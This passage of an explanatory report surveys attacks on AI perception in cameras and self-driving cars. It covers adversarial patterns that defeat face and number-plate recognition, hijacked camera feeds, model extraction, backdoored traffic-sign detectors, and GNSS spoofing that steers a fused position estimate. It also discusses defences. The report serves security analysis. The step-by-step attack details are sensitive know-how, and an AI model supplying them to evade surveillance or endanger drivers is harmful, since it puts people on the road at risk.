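Checking whether the tracked box behaves like a person gives limited protection. One such defence, PercepGuard, flagged 60.7% of the original attacks but only 2.8% of attacks adapted to avoid it. Another, VOGUES, flagged 52.4% of adapted attacks but also 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas.

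Xie and colleagues point out that the same technique could help someone defend themselves against a stalker's drone. They reported the weakness to the manufacturers before publishing.

### Misreading faces and number plates

Attacks on face recognition can aim for evasion, which *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) calls dodging, or impersonation. Evasion makes the numbers computed from the attacker's face too different from the attacker's stored numbers to match. Impersonation makes them similar enough to match someone else's. Impersonation is usually harder because the numbers must move towards those of a chosen person, whereas any large enough change works for evasion.

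Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested whether a pattern on a phone screen held near the mouth could prevent face recognition. They optimised the pattern on three public models, then tried it on an unnamed commercial camera whose software they couldn't inspect. Five volunteers each tried five patterns, five times per pattern, and the camera failed to identify them in up to 56% of attempts. With earlier patterns shown on the same phone, it failed in 24% to 28%. A blank screen or random pattern didn't prevent recognition, so the effect wasn't simply due to the phone covering part of the face.

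The camera controlled access, so someone who evaded it would only lock themselves out. Evading recognition would be more useful to a person on a watch list, but street cameras capture faces from farther away and at more angles. Leonenkova and colleagues also tested Face++, a commercial online service, but they reported only the similarity between images with and without the pattern, which doesn't show how often the service would have failed to recognise someone.

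*Ghost Attack* (2026) uses Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion from the nineteenth century, for both evasion and impersonation. A partly reflective surface between the face and the camera adds the reflection of a second face to the picture. Ignoring absorbed light, the camera receives approximately:

(1 − *R*) × attacker's face + *R* × second face

*R* is the share of light that the surface reflects. The mixture can match the second person while looking normal enough to pass checks for masks or blended photographs. The attack deceived every recognition model tested, though with varying success. It needs a surface in front of the camera, which seems more plausible at an unattended terminal than on a busy street. *Adversarial Camouflage* notes that physical face attacks often need special equipment or a pattern made for one person.

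Number-plate readers usually find the plate first and then read its characters. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) attacked both stages with a printed border that leaves the plate uncovered. The pattern lowers the detector's confidence and enlarges the box it draws around the plate, so the image passed to the second stage includes the border.

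The attackers designed the border for one car, one plate and an open-source reader, fast-alpr, whose internals they knew. Under the best conditions, it reduced correct readings by 60%, and the reader output the attackers' chosen number 18% of the time. That number differed from the real one by only two characters, so imitating an unrelated plate would probably be harder.

A car can still be traced after a 60% reduction. A reader that normally gets 80% of images right would still get 32% right. With five independent images of a passing car, it would read the plate correctly at least once about 85% of the time, although it would have to recognise which reading was correct. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that the border is legal in Texas, citing the state's traffic code and earlier cases. AI coding assistants wrote all the code and the attack cost less than $100, so developing similar attacks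 may not take much expertise or money.

### Flooding the operator with false alarms

An attacker can also add the ghost detections that Dela Cruz and colleagues describe, without changing the real ones. These might come from a printed figure, a pattern that a detector mistakes for a person, or a false shape inside a thermal camera.

Suppose a guard normally receives 10 alerts a night, 2 of which are real. If an attacker adds 90 false ones, the share of real alerts falls from 20% to 2%. At two minutes per alert, checking them all would take 3 hours and 20 minutes instead of 20 minutes. The detector may still find every intruder, but the guard may reach the important alert too late or stop checking carefully. Tests of a detector's accuracy can't measure how soon that would happen, because it depends on the guard and the workplace.

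The obvious response to false alarms is to make the alarm less sensitive, which can help an attacker who wants to hide. In the earlier example, an attack that hid the person in 90% of frames still had a 99% chance of setting off an alarm within 60 windows. If the operator raises the requirement from 3 detections in 10 frames to 5, that chance falls to about 9%. An attacker could therefore raise false alarms for several nights, wait for the operator to change the setting, and then use clothing that would have failed under the old setting.

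## What the network connection adds

The attacks described so far require someone to get a signal, a pattern or an object in front of the sensor. A network connection lets an intruder in another country interfere with the same system, and a method that works on one device may work on thousands. The connection can also give attackers information that makes physical attacks easier.

### Taking over the camera

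An intruder who controls a camera can watch its video, change its settings or replace the live picture. Replacing the picture can hide people more reliably than any adversarial pattern on clothing, which usually fails in some frames. A recording of an empty corridor hides everyone in every frame, even when the detector works correctly.

In a demonstration that Sophos described in August 2019, researchers inserted themselves between a surveillance camera and its recorder and impersonated each device to the other. They captured some of the camera's video and made the recorder show it instead of the live feed. They could also block the feed, though a guard is more likely to notice a blank screen. *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (2025) describes smaller edits, in which forgers copy, insert or reorder individual frames.

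Attackers mostly used the large break-ins reported in 2025 and 2026 to spy. CISA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies*, a May 2025 advisory from agencies in 11 countries, covers a Russian military intelligence campaign. TechCentral.ie (2025) reported arrests in South Korea. *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, investigates a campaign against cameras made by the Chinese company Dahua. *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports a warning from Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA.

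| Source | Devices | Likely cause | What the intruders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Sample of over 10,000 targeted since March 2022, 81% of attempts in Ukraine | Default or guessed passwords | Probably tracked aid shipments |
| TechCentral.ie | Over 120,000 | Weak security settings, such as easy passwords | Sold private footage |
| *Operation CameraSwarm* | Over 14,530 in 35 days | Mostly guessed passwords | Collected images and logins |
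| Antoniuk | Not stated | Cloud access combined with weak passwords or old software | Changed settings and added accounts |

The CISA figure counts attempts, not successful takeovers. The Hunt.io case is unusually well documented because the operator left a server open and the company recovered 2,616 files from it. The operator gained access to 12,324 addresses by guessing passwords. Another 1,923 cameras had login flaws public since 2021, and the operator gave each one an account that survives a password change. Anyone with the serial number could reach the remaining 283 through Dahua's cloud service, in most cases without a password.

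Guessing passwords rarely worked on any particular device. Three attempts on the same list of about 55,000 addresses succeeded for 0%, 0.044% and 0.38% of them. But 0.38% is still about 200 devices, and an attacker can try the whole list with little effort.

A flaw in central management software can expose a whole installation. In 2025, Claroty disclosed four flaws in software from the camera maker Axis that let an intruder watch, hijack or shut down every feed. Claroty found more than 6,500 servers exposing the affected service to the internet. Axis released fixes and knew of no public exploits.

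Access to a feed also helps with physical attacks, because an intruder can check how an adversarial pattern looks through that camera. An intruder may also be able to change the camera's view. According to Antoniuk, Ukraine's security service said in January 2024 that Russian intelligence had re-aimed two hacked cameras in Kyiv to watch air defences. A model analysing video from such a camera could miss everyone in the area it was meant to cover, even if it correctly detected every person in view.

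The evidence that an intruder can replace a live feed to deceive a learned model comes from demonstrations, not from these recent cases. However, an intruder who can change a camera's settings already has much of the access this attack requires.

### Stealing the model

A device that runs its model on board contains a copy of that model. An attacker who buys the device and extracts the model moves from black-box to white-box access.

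In *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) tested this on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small Nvidia computer for machines such as robots. Its main processor and AI hardware share memory, so someone with administrator ("root") access can read a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. Naskar recovered every byte of three models without exploiting a software flaw, but already had root access, which the manufacturer of a commercial product would try to prevent.

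In December 2023, researchers from TU Berlin told the CCC, a German hackers' association, how they had gained root access to Tesla's Autopilot computer by briefly disturbing its supply voltage. They bought the circuit board from a scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. The attack let them extract code, user data and a secret key unique to that computer. This doesn't show that they could copy a working driving model, which a manufacturer might encrypt separately.

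Attackers can sometimes extract a model using software alone. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted a model that detects sensitive images on Android phones, then used it to bypass the detection. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which 41% of phone apps with machine learning left their models unprotected, and 66% of the protected ones were still extractable. About 80% of the apps therefore had models that were either unprotected or extractable (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66). Cameras and cars may be better protected, so the figure mainly shows that encryption alone often fails.

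An attacker who can't read the memory could try to work out the weights from the device's power consumption. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) found this much harder than recovering an encryption key, even with simulated power measurements that had no noise, which is the best case for an attacker.

| Target | Measurements needed |
|---|---|
| Key for AES, a standard encryption method | Fewer than 10 |
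| Simple image model with 8 layers | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, with 11 layers | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, with 21 layers | More than 200,000 |

The model figures are for a copy about as accurate as the original, not an exact one. With realistic noise, even the first layer required more than ten million measurements.

Rounding is one reason. The 16-bit numbers in these models can represent 8 and about 8.008, but nothing in between. If a running total is 8, adding either 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so the measurement can't show which number the model added. An approximate copy may still be good enough for designing adversarial examples that also work on the original.

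Naskar proposes keeping the weights encrypted in shared memory and decrypting them only inside the AI hardware. The encrypted block *C* combines a block of weights *M* with a secret sequence of bits *K*:

*C* = *M* ⊕ *K*

The symbol ⊕ means flipping each bit of *M* where *K* has a 1. If two blocks used the same *K*, an attacker could combine them to cancel it out:

*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *M*₁ ⊕ *M*₂

Models often contain many zeros, and if *M*₂ is all zeros, the result is *M*₁, unencrypted. The design therefore calculates a different *K* for each block from its memory address. Naskar projects that this would reduce maximum memory speed by only 1.6%, but the chip doesn't exist yet. The design doesn't cover attacks that measure the decryption hardware's power consumption.

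### Poisoned models and updates

Cars or cameras of the same type often run the same model, so one bad update can affect all of them. Gupta and Passerone include data poisoning, in which an attacker adds misleading examples to the training data, among eight types of attack on vehicle vision. The attacker sometimes does this to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.

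The trigger can be a physical object. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a traffic sign detector partly on pictures of stop signs with a small added mark, which they labelled as speed limit signs. In simplified form, the training minimised:

(sum over clean images of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)) + (sum over marked images of *L*(*f*(*x*′), *c*))

*L* measures the error of the model *f*. The clean images *x* have the correct label *y*, while the marked images *x*′ have the attacker's label *c*. Training on the clean images keeps the model accurate on ordinary signs, and training on the marked ones teaches it to respond to the trigger.

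The detector mistook more than 90% of the marked stop signs for speed limit signs but performed about as well as a normal detector on clean images. It also misread a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it. The detector is long out of date, but the training method isn't specific to its design. An ordinary sticky note was enough because the team had built the weakness into the model, whereas an adversarial patch has to exploit an existing weakness.

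Normal testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If the trigger appears by chance in one image in 100,000, the probability that a test set of 10,000 images includes it is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

Even then, the error would look like an ordinary mistake. Releasing an update to a few vehicles first can catch many faults, but it wouldn't help if the attacker waited for the full release before using the trigger.

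Manufacturers need the same update channel to repair flaws. In June 2026, for example, Dahua released software fixing several security flaws (Dahua, 2026). Such fixes protect only the devices that install them, and in the Hunt.io case some cameras still had login flaws five years after disclosure. Automatic updates would help, but they also make the update server a more valuable target. Göteborgs universitet's *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker* similarly warns that connected cars' weak points have moved from onboard computers to apps and cloud services.

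### False reports from other vehicles

In shared perception, vehicles and roadside units exchange sensor data or detections. A car can then learn about a pedestrian hidden behind a parked lorry, but a dishonest participant can also report a pedestrian who doesn't exist.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who takes part in the exchange between vehicles and alters the data sent to the others. The false data can make them detect an object that isn't there or miss a real one. The attacks succeeded in more than 86% of simulated cases.

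Their defence has each vehicle share a map of free and occupied areas. Software then checks for contradictions, such as a reported car where another vehicle's sensors show empty road. In simulation, this detected 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3%.

A 3% false-warning rate could still be a nuisance. If it applied to each check, a car making ten checks a second would get a false warning about every three seconds. Requiring three warnings in a row would reduce the false-warning rate to about 0.003% (0.03³), but would also cut detection over any three checks to about 77% (0.915³). Both figures hold only if errors are independent, which they would not be with a persistent blind spot.

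Cross-checking also needs views of the same place from at least two honest participants, but shared perception is most useful where only one participant can see and no other can contradict a false report. A false report of a pedestrian behind the lorry might therefore pass the check, and the receiving car would have to decide whether to slow down without confirmation. These results predate 2025, and *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) shows that researchers are still developing attacks on such systems.

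### Signatures and separate networks

A digital signature shows who signed a piece of data and whether anyone has changed it since. A manufacturer can sign firmware, the software built into a device, and the device can refuse to install any version without a valid signature. Model files can be signed in the same way. The device can then reject an update that an intruder altered in transit, but the manufacturer could still unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data.

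Cameras can sign their video too. To protect the order of the frames, a camera can calculate a code *h*ₜ for each frame and sign it:

*h*ₜ = *H*(frameₜ, timeₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁)

*H* is a hash function, which produces a short code that changes unpredictably if any of its input changes. Because each code depends on the previous one, copying, removing or reordering frames breaks the chain. The recorder can detect an old recording by checking its time against a reliable clock. This scheme would have stopped the 2019 replay, since the researchers had access to the connection between the two devices but not to a signing key.

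Signing is less effective if the intruder controls the camera itself, because the camera might sign the false video. A secure chip can make the key harder to steal, but the TU Berlin team extracted a secret key, so attackers with physical access may still succeed. Giving each device its own key limits the damage from a stolen key to that device.

Messages sent within a machine also need protection. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven flaws in CAN XL, a new standard for communication between a car's onboard computers. An attacker who already controls one of the computers could replace messages or take another computer offline. The researchers recommended authenticating messages and monitoring for unusual activity. Few production cars use CAN XL yet, so manufacturers still have time to fix the flaws.

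*Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026) tested a different check for robots. After an intruder changed unencrypted speed commands on the network, the team made the controller vary the timing of its messages by small random amounts, creating a pattern that tampering may disturb. A separate monitor detected the intruder's change to the network's address records in all ten trials.

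Network separation keeps cameras apart from office computers and other important systems, so an intruder who breaks into one can't easily reach the rest. CISA recommends it. As an example of why it matters, 404 Media describes how the hacking group Akira got into an organisation through an unsecured webcam after security measures had blocked its first attempt. In October 2026, *Hackers are breaking into company networks via hacked CCTV camera software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported similar break-ins.

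CERT-UA warned that Dahua's cloud service could make cameras accessible even behind a firewall, because the cameras themselves connect to the service. Owners therefore need to restrict outgoing connections as well as incoming ones, and turn off remote access if they don't use it.

A valid signature proves which sensor sent the data, but not whether the scene was set up to mislead the system. A camera facing a poster of a pedestrian will sign its recording of the poster, and a LiDAR sensor will sign a point cloud that includes a false wall created by a mirror.

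## Which sensor errors survive fusion and change what the system does

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene or of the vehicle's position. It can correct errors that a digital signature can't, because a false image of a pedestrian usually has no matching object in the LiDAR data. But Xiao and colleagues conclude that neither fusion nor closed-loop control fully protects a system against out-of-band inputs. An error causes harm only if it persists through fusion, tracking, prediction and planning.

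### Early and late fusion

Khan and colleagues distinguish two main ways to combine a camera with LiDAR. One of them, early fusion, joins the raw data, or features such as edges and shapes, before the system detects objects. The software uses the sensors' known positions to match LiDAR points to parts of the image, and one network then detects objects in the combined data.

Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor and matches the results. The software projects each LiDAR box into the camera image and compares it with the camera's own boxes:

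overlap = (area that both boxes cover)/(area that at least one box covers)

Two detections count as the same object if their overlap, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is above a threshold. For example, two boxes of 40 by 100 pixels offset horizontally by 10 pixels have an overlap of 3,000/5,000, or 0.6. If the offset is 20 pixels, the overlap is only 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would match the first pair but not the second.

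What an attacker has to do then depends on how the system treats a detection that has no match.

| Rule | To hide a real object | To create a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an object if either sensor detects it | Fool both sensors | Fool one sensor |
| Keep an object only if both sensors detect it | Fool one sensor | Fool both sensors |

Suppose an attack on each sensor works 80% of the time, independently of the other. If the system reports an object when either sensor detects it, an attacker who targets both sensors hides an object 64% of the time and creates a false one 96% of the time. If the system requires both sensors to detect the object, the two figures swap, so hiding an object becomes easier and creating a false one becomes harder.

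Real systems can use more complicated rules. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, used fixed rules to match detections and decide which sensor took priority. Engineers can inspect such rules more easily than a neural network.

With early fusion, the network learns during training how much weight to give each sensor. If it relies mainly on the camera for some objects, attacking the camera alone may be enough. *AdvMTO* (2026) cites research in which patches that affected only the camera compromised models that also used LiDAR. If the attacker has to falsify both sensors' data, timing also matters, because at 50 km/h a delay of 50 milliseconds between the two signals moves the false features about 0.7 metres apart.

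### How a false position can take over

Many vehicles combine GNSS, LiDAR and IMU data with a Kalman filter, which weights each measurement according to its uncertainty. The filter predicts the vehicle's position from its motion, then corrects the prediction when a new measurement arrives. In one dimension, the correction is:

*x*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*), where *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*)

Here *x* is the predicted position and *z* is the measured one. *P* and *R* are their variances, which express how uncertain each is. The gain *K* is the share of the difference *z* − *x* that the filter adds to *x*.

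Suppose the GNSS variance *R* is 0.25 m² and an attacker shifts the GNSS position 2 metres to the side. If the filter's prediction has a low variance *P* of 0.01 m², the gain is about 0.04 and the estimate moves 0.08 metres. If *P* is 1 m², the gain is 0.8 and the estimate moves 1.6 metres.

Most filters also have an outlier test, which rejects measurements that are too far from the prediction. A common version calculates a score:

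*χ*² = (*z* − *x*)²/(*P* + *R*)

The filter treats the measurement as an outlier if its score is above 3.841. About 5% of genuine measurements would score that high. The table shows the results of this test for the 2-metre offset.

| Prediction variance *P* | Gain *K* | Shift if accepted | Outlier score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m² | 0.04 | 0.08 m | 15.4 | Rejected |
| 0.1 m² | 0.29 | 0.57 m | 11.4 | Rejected |
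| 1 m² | 0.80 | 1.60 m | 3.2 | Accepted |

A filter is more vulnerable when its estimate is uncertain, because it is more likely to accept a false position and gives that position more weight.

Once the filter has accepted the false position, it may reject a correct one. In the last row, the variance falls to (1 − *K*)*P* = 0.2 m² after the update, so the filter treats an estimate that is 1.6 metres off as fairly precise. If a correct LiDAR position with a variance of 0.25 m² arrives next, its outlier score is 1.6²/(0.2 + 0.25) = 5.7, and the filter discards it. The attacker's signal then becomes the main source of position data.

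In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen, Won and colleagues found this "take-over effect" in Apollo's positioning software, which is normally accurate to about 5 centimetres. They searched for the most damaging sequence of false GNSS positions in each ten-second period. With noise-free synthetic data, even the most damaging sequence moved the estimate by less than 8 centimetres. With data from a real four-minute drive, the error stayed below the 0.895 metres needed to take a car off a local road in 76% of the periods, but in 14% it grew exponentially and passed 2 metres.

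These vulnerable periods occurred mainly when the filter and the LiDAR positioning were both unusually uncertain. An attacker outside the car can't measure that uncertainty, so the team designed an attack, FusionRipper, that detects its effects. The attacker follows the victim's car, shifts its GNSS position by a small constant amount and watches how the car moves within its lane. If the car drifts noticeably, the filter has probably started to accept the false positions, and the attacker rapidly increases the offset. If the false shift moves the car's estimated position to the right, the car steers left to return to what its software calculates as the middle of the lane.

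The table shows how often different attacks caused a large enough position error on the real drive when they could last two minutes.

| Attack | Enough to leave the road | Enough to enter the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Small constant offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing offset only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random offsets | 3.7% | 0.2% |

On recordings of six drives, FusionRipper succeeded at least 97% of the time at sending the vehicle off the road and 91.3% at sending it into the oncoming lane. These rates come from choosing the best attack settings for each recording afterwards. When the researchers chose the settings in advance using other recordings, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. To choose settings in advance, a real attacker would need about 42 trial rides of 90 seconds each in the same model of vehicle.

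In two simulated scenarios with the complete Apollo software, the car left its lane and hit a road barrier or a stop sign. Apollo's object detection couldn't prevent this because the system relied on its position estimate alone to stay in its lane.

The team never attacked a real self-driving vehicle, partly because the law restricts GNSS spoofing. They also assumed the attacker could control the false position to within about 6 centimetres. Tripling this error reduced the success rates to 84.3% and 74.2%. Real GNSS spoofing is often accurate only to within metres, so the filter might reject the false positions, and it is uncertain how well the attack would work from a following car.

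*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) still cites FusionRipper and a later attack, Ghost Navigator, as threats to fused positioning. In *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection*, Jung and Yoon (2025) used an external IMU to make false GPS positions consistent with a vehicle's motion, and the false values entered the fused estimate undetected. A camera can provide a more independent check because GNSS spoofing doesn't move the painted lane lines. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) detected every FusionRipper attack in their recorded tests this way.

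### Deceiving the camera and LiDAR together

Cao and colleagues attacked a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data by changing an object's shape, which affects both sensors. A sticker changes an object's colour but barely affects a LiDAR scan. Their software started with an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated the camera image and LiDAR scan it would produce, then repeatedly adjusted its surface until the detector missed it. The finished cone looked slightly worn or broken.

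| Test | Sensors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three types of object, each in 100 recorded road scenes | Camera and LiDAR, simulated | Missed in more than 91% of cases |
| 3D-printed object in front of a vehicle | LiDAR only | Missed in 107 of 108 scans |
| 3D-printed object in a miniature scene | Camera and LiDAR | Missed at 85% to 90% of 20 positions |
| Apollo driving in a simulator | Camera and LiDAR, simulated | Hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none |

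Cao and colleagues had white-box knowledge of the fusion software, but objects optimised for one fusion algorithm also worked on others about 75% of the time. The physical results are incomplete because the full-size test covered only LiDAR and the test with both sensors used a miniature scene. A car with radar might still detect the cone, though Khan and colleagues cite research from 2024 on objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time.

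The systems Cao and colleagues tested are now out of date, but newer work addresses some of the attack's limitations. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes shaped objects designed without white-box access, using only the confidence scores from camera and fusion detectors. A commercial car probably wouldn't reveal them, so the attacker would have to design the object against another model and hope it also worked on the car's. *AdvMTO* aims to keep an object hidden from detectors that combine several successive frames, by simulating what both sensors record over time.

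An attacker can also get a false LiDAR object through fusion without deceiving the camera. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with the "frustum attack". A camera measures an object's direction much better than its distance, so the box around a car in the image corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region, or frustum, that widens with distance. LiDAR points anywhere in this region line up with the box. If an attacker adds false points behind a real car, the camera's detection of that car can appear to confirm them.

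Matching boxes by overlap limits this attack but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the real car is at distance *d*, and the attacker creates a false car of the same size at a greater distance *d′* in the same direction. The false car's box is smaller in both width and height, so if the boxes have the same centre:

overlap = (*d*/*d′*)²

With a threshold of 0.5, a car 20 metres away could appear up to about 28 metres away and still match the camera's box. But the real car also produces LiDAR points, so the false detection has to replace or outweigh the correct one.

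The frustum attack compromised models from three fusion designs, which combined the sensors' features, detections or tracks. It needed only tens of false points and no knowledge of the detection software, which makes it more practical than attacks that require white-box access. However, the attacker still has to place the points accurately, which is difficult on newer LiDAR sensors because they randomize their pulse timing.

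Khan and colleagues simulated a third approach, which combines infrared light aimed at the camera with false LiDAR points. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded road scene and added a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR scan. The detector gave the fake pedestrian a confidence score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

This result is weak evidence about fusion. The team reports one successful example but no overall success rate, and a pasted picture is much clearer than an infrared projection might be. The team also calls the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but elsewhere in the survey lists it among methods that process only LiDAR data. If the detector used only the LiDAR points, the picture had no effect on the result.

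### From a false object to hard braking

Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers for their 2025 survey of sensor attacks and developed the System Error Propagation Graph to follow errors beyond detection. Each graph starts with a physical attack, continues through the resulting software errors, and ends with an effect such as braking or a collision. The links have conditions. For example, a false LiDAR object produces a false object in the fused output only if the LiDAR data dominates the fusion.

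The graph also records properties of each error. Three are especially important, namely precision (how closely the attacker controls the error), continuity (how reliably it lasts from frame to frame) and distance (how close to the victim's car it appears). A false object that appears in only one scan, 60 metres away, will probably have no effect, while one that stays 10 metres ahead could trigger emergency braking.

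These properties can change as the error moves through the system. Tracking fills in missing detections, which hinders removal attacks but makes an intermittent false object more continuous. Prediction estimates where an object will be in a few seconds, which can turn a distant error into a close one.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a false vehicle created by a LiDAR attack. A convincing false object is hard to create within about 5 metres of the victim's car, so instead of placing the vehicle directly in front, the attacker can create a moving one farther away that causes the car's software to predict a collision.

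Suppose the false vehicle is 30 metres ahead in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side. It travels 8 metres per second more slowly than the victim and moves sideways towards the victim's lane at 1 metre per second. If the software extrapolates this motion for 3 seconds, it predicts that the false vehicle will be 6 metres ahead and 0.5 metres to the side. The planner may then brake hard, although the attacker never had to place a point closer than 30 metres.

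The attacker still has to make the vehicle's movement look continuous. At ten scans per second, a sideways speed of 1 metre per second means a shift of 10 centimetres per scan. If the false points jump by 30 centimetres at random, the tracker may need many scans to detect the sideways movement, or may reject the object. Zhang and colleagues consider the necessary control achievable with existing equipment, which seems plausible mainly for older sensors without random timing. They also cite earlier work on misleading prediction software, in which sustaining an error over six frames was considerably harder than causing it in one.

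Other errors are dangerous only in particular situations. A missed stop sign may have no consequences at an empty junction, and the danger of detecting a vehicle late depends on how fast the two vehicles are approaching each other. An attacker has to create a dangerous situation or wait for one.

Zhang and colleagues also tried three less obvious attack paths, using recorded driving data and publicly available models for detection, tracking and prediction.

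| Error introduced | Effect |
|---|---|
| The label of a nearby car changed to "motorcycle" for half a second | The tracker discarded the car's history, and the system stopped predicting its path |
| LiDAR data arrived one second late | The fused detector misplaced objects and missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead |
| The car's own position was wrong by less than a metre | The system predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car |

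The first result shows why a detector's errors can be hard to rank by severity. The detector still reported an object in the right place, so a test that counted only missed objects would have recorded no failure. But the tracker treated cars and motorcycles separately, so it started a new track that had too little history to make a prediction from.

The second result shows that fusion can create an error even when each sensor's data was originally correct. If a LiDAR scan is one second older than the camera image it is fused with, an object with a relative speed of 15 metres per second will have moved 15 metres between the two. Earlier attacks caused delays of more than 8 seconds in some cases, though the effect depends heavily on the fusion model.

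All three experiments started with the error already in the data or software. They show what could happen after a successful sensor attack, but not how often an attacker could produce the necessary error on the road.

### What tests on complete systems add

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, only 4 of which had been tested under sensor fusion. Only 7 of the 48 studies covered by Khan and colleagues examined fusion. Papers on single-sensor attacks often recommended fusion as a defence without testing it against the attack. It is therefore unknown whether a second sensor would correct the errors caused by most published attacks.

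Adding a tracker and a predictor to a detector makes a test more realistic, but the test may still exaggerate the danger because it lacks safeguards that a real system has. Earlier research used objects beside a parked car to make prediction software forecast that the car would move, which caused the victim vehicle to brake. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo may not predict the path of an object that is moving too slowly, so the same attack would fail on Apollo. Apollo also smooths an object's past movement before predicting its path, and often relies on lane markings instead of the neural network that researchers have attacked.

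Tests on a simplified system can also miss a weakness. Apollo and Autoware both use an object's type when they match new detections to existing tracks. An attack that repeatedly changes the type could break the track in these systems but would seem harmless in a test with a tracker that ignores object types.

The propagation graph helps identify such differences, but it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. In a study, 15 researchers each reviewed the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated their graph correct or largely correct on every aspect of accuracy, but only 53% approved of how it represented uncertainty.

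The graph also assumes separate modules for detection, tracking, prediction and planning. Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded systems in which one network handles the whole driving task, so their findings may apply less directly to newer designs such as Waymo's, whose parts are trained together. A jointly trained system could learn to compensate for errors in one part, or react to a false signal in a way the graph doesn't cover. Only an end-to-end test of the particular system can show which happens.

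### Telling attacks from ordinary failures

The experiments on fusion used recorded data, simulators or test equipment. They show that some attacks are possible, but not whether anyone has used them against vehicles in ordinary use.

Crash totals don't answer this question either. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes involving automated vehicles that were reported to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, between July 2021 and May 2024. These crashes could have many causes, including another driver's mistake, so the total doesn't show how many involved deliberate interference with a sensor.

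The best field evidence in these studies concerns ships. Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that identified 9,883 GNSS spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia from 2016 onwards. These events show that GNSS spoofing happens on a large scale outside laboratories, but not that attackers can carry out FusionRipper, which requires them to follow one moving car and control its false position precisely. Researchers have also spoofed the GNSS position of Tesla cars, but this isn't evidence of criminal use.

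Deliberate attacks and accidental failures can look the same in a car's records. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety engineering traditionally deals with random faults and security with deliberate attacks. But an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same LiDAR error. Tall buildings can also disturb satellite signals and shift a GNSS position without any attacker.

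If attacks are rare, even a good test for them will mostly flag ordinary failures. Suppose 1,000 unexplained braking incidents include one attack, and a test recognises 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary failures. It would flag about 10 ordinary failures and probably the one attack. Investigators would then need other evidence, such as a suspicious object at the roadside or several cars making the same error at the same place and time.

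They would also need the original sensor data, because a list of detected objects may record a false pedestrian in exactly the same form as a real one. Camera images and LiDAR scans could show whether the sensors disagreed, and records of satellite signal strength could show a sudden change when a spoofing transmitter came into range.

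## Hardening the sensor and the model

Fusion can correct an error only if another sensor contradicts it, so designers also try to stop errors earlier, in the sensor's circuits and in the model that interprets its readings. Changes to the sensor mainly reduce out-of-band inputs such as ultrasound and radio interference. They don't help against a printed pattern, which the camera records correctly, so the defense against it has to be in the model.

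### Measures that work for many sensors

Xiao and colleagues rated 15 kinds of defence against four types of interference: sound, laser light, radio waves through the air, and electrical signals travelling along cables. The ratings are their judgement of published work, not measurements. The table gives six of them. A transducer is the part of a sensor that converts a physical signal into an electrical one.

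| Measure | Interference covered | Cost | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive transducer | All except cables | Low | Medium |
| Better filters | All four | Medium | High |
| Shielding | All four | Medium | Medium |
| Randomisation, such as random sampling times | All four | Low | Low |
| Anomaly detection, including dummy circuits | All four | Medium | High |
| Redundant sensors | All except cables | High | High |

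If a better filter weakens an unwanted frequency 100-fold, the attacker needs a signal 100 times stronger or has to move much closer. The amplitude of sound in open air is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so an attack that worked from 7.7 metres would now work only from about 8 centimetres.

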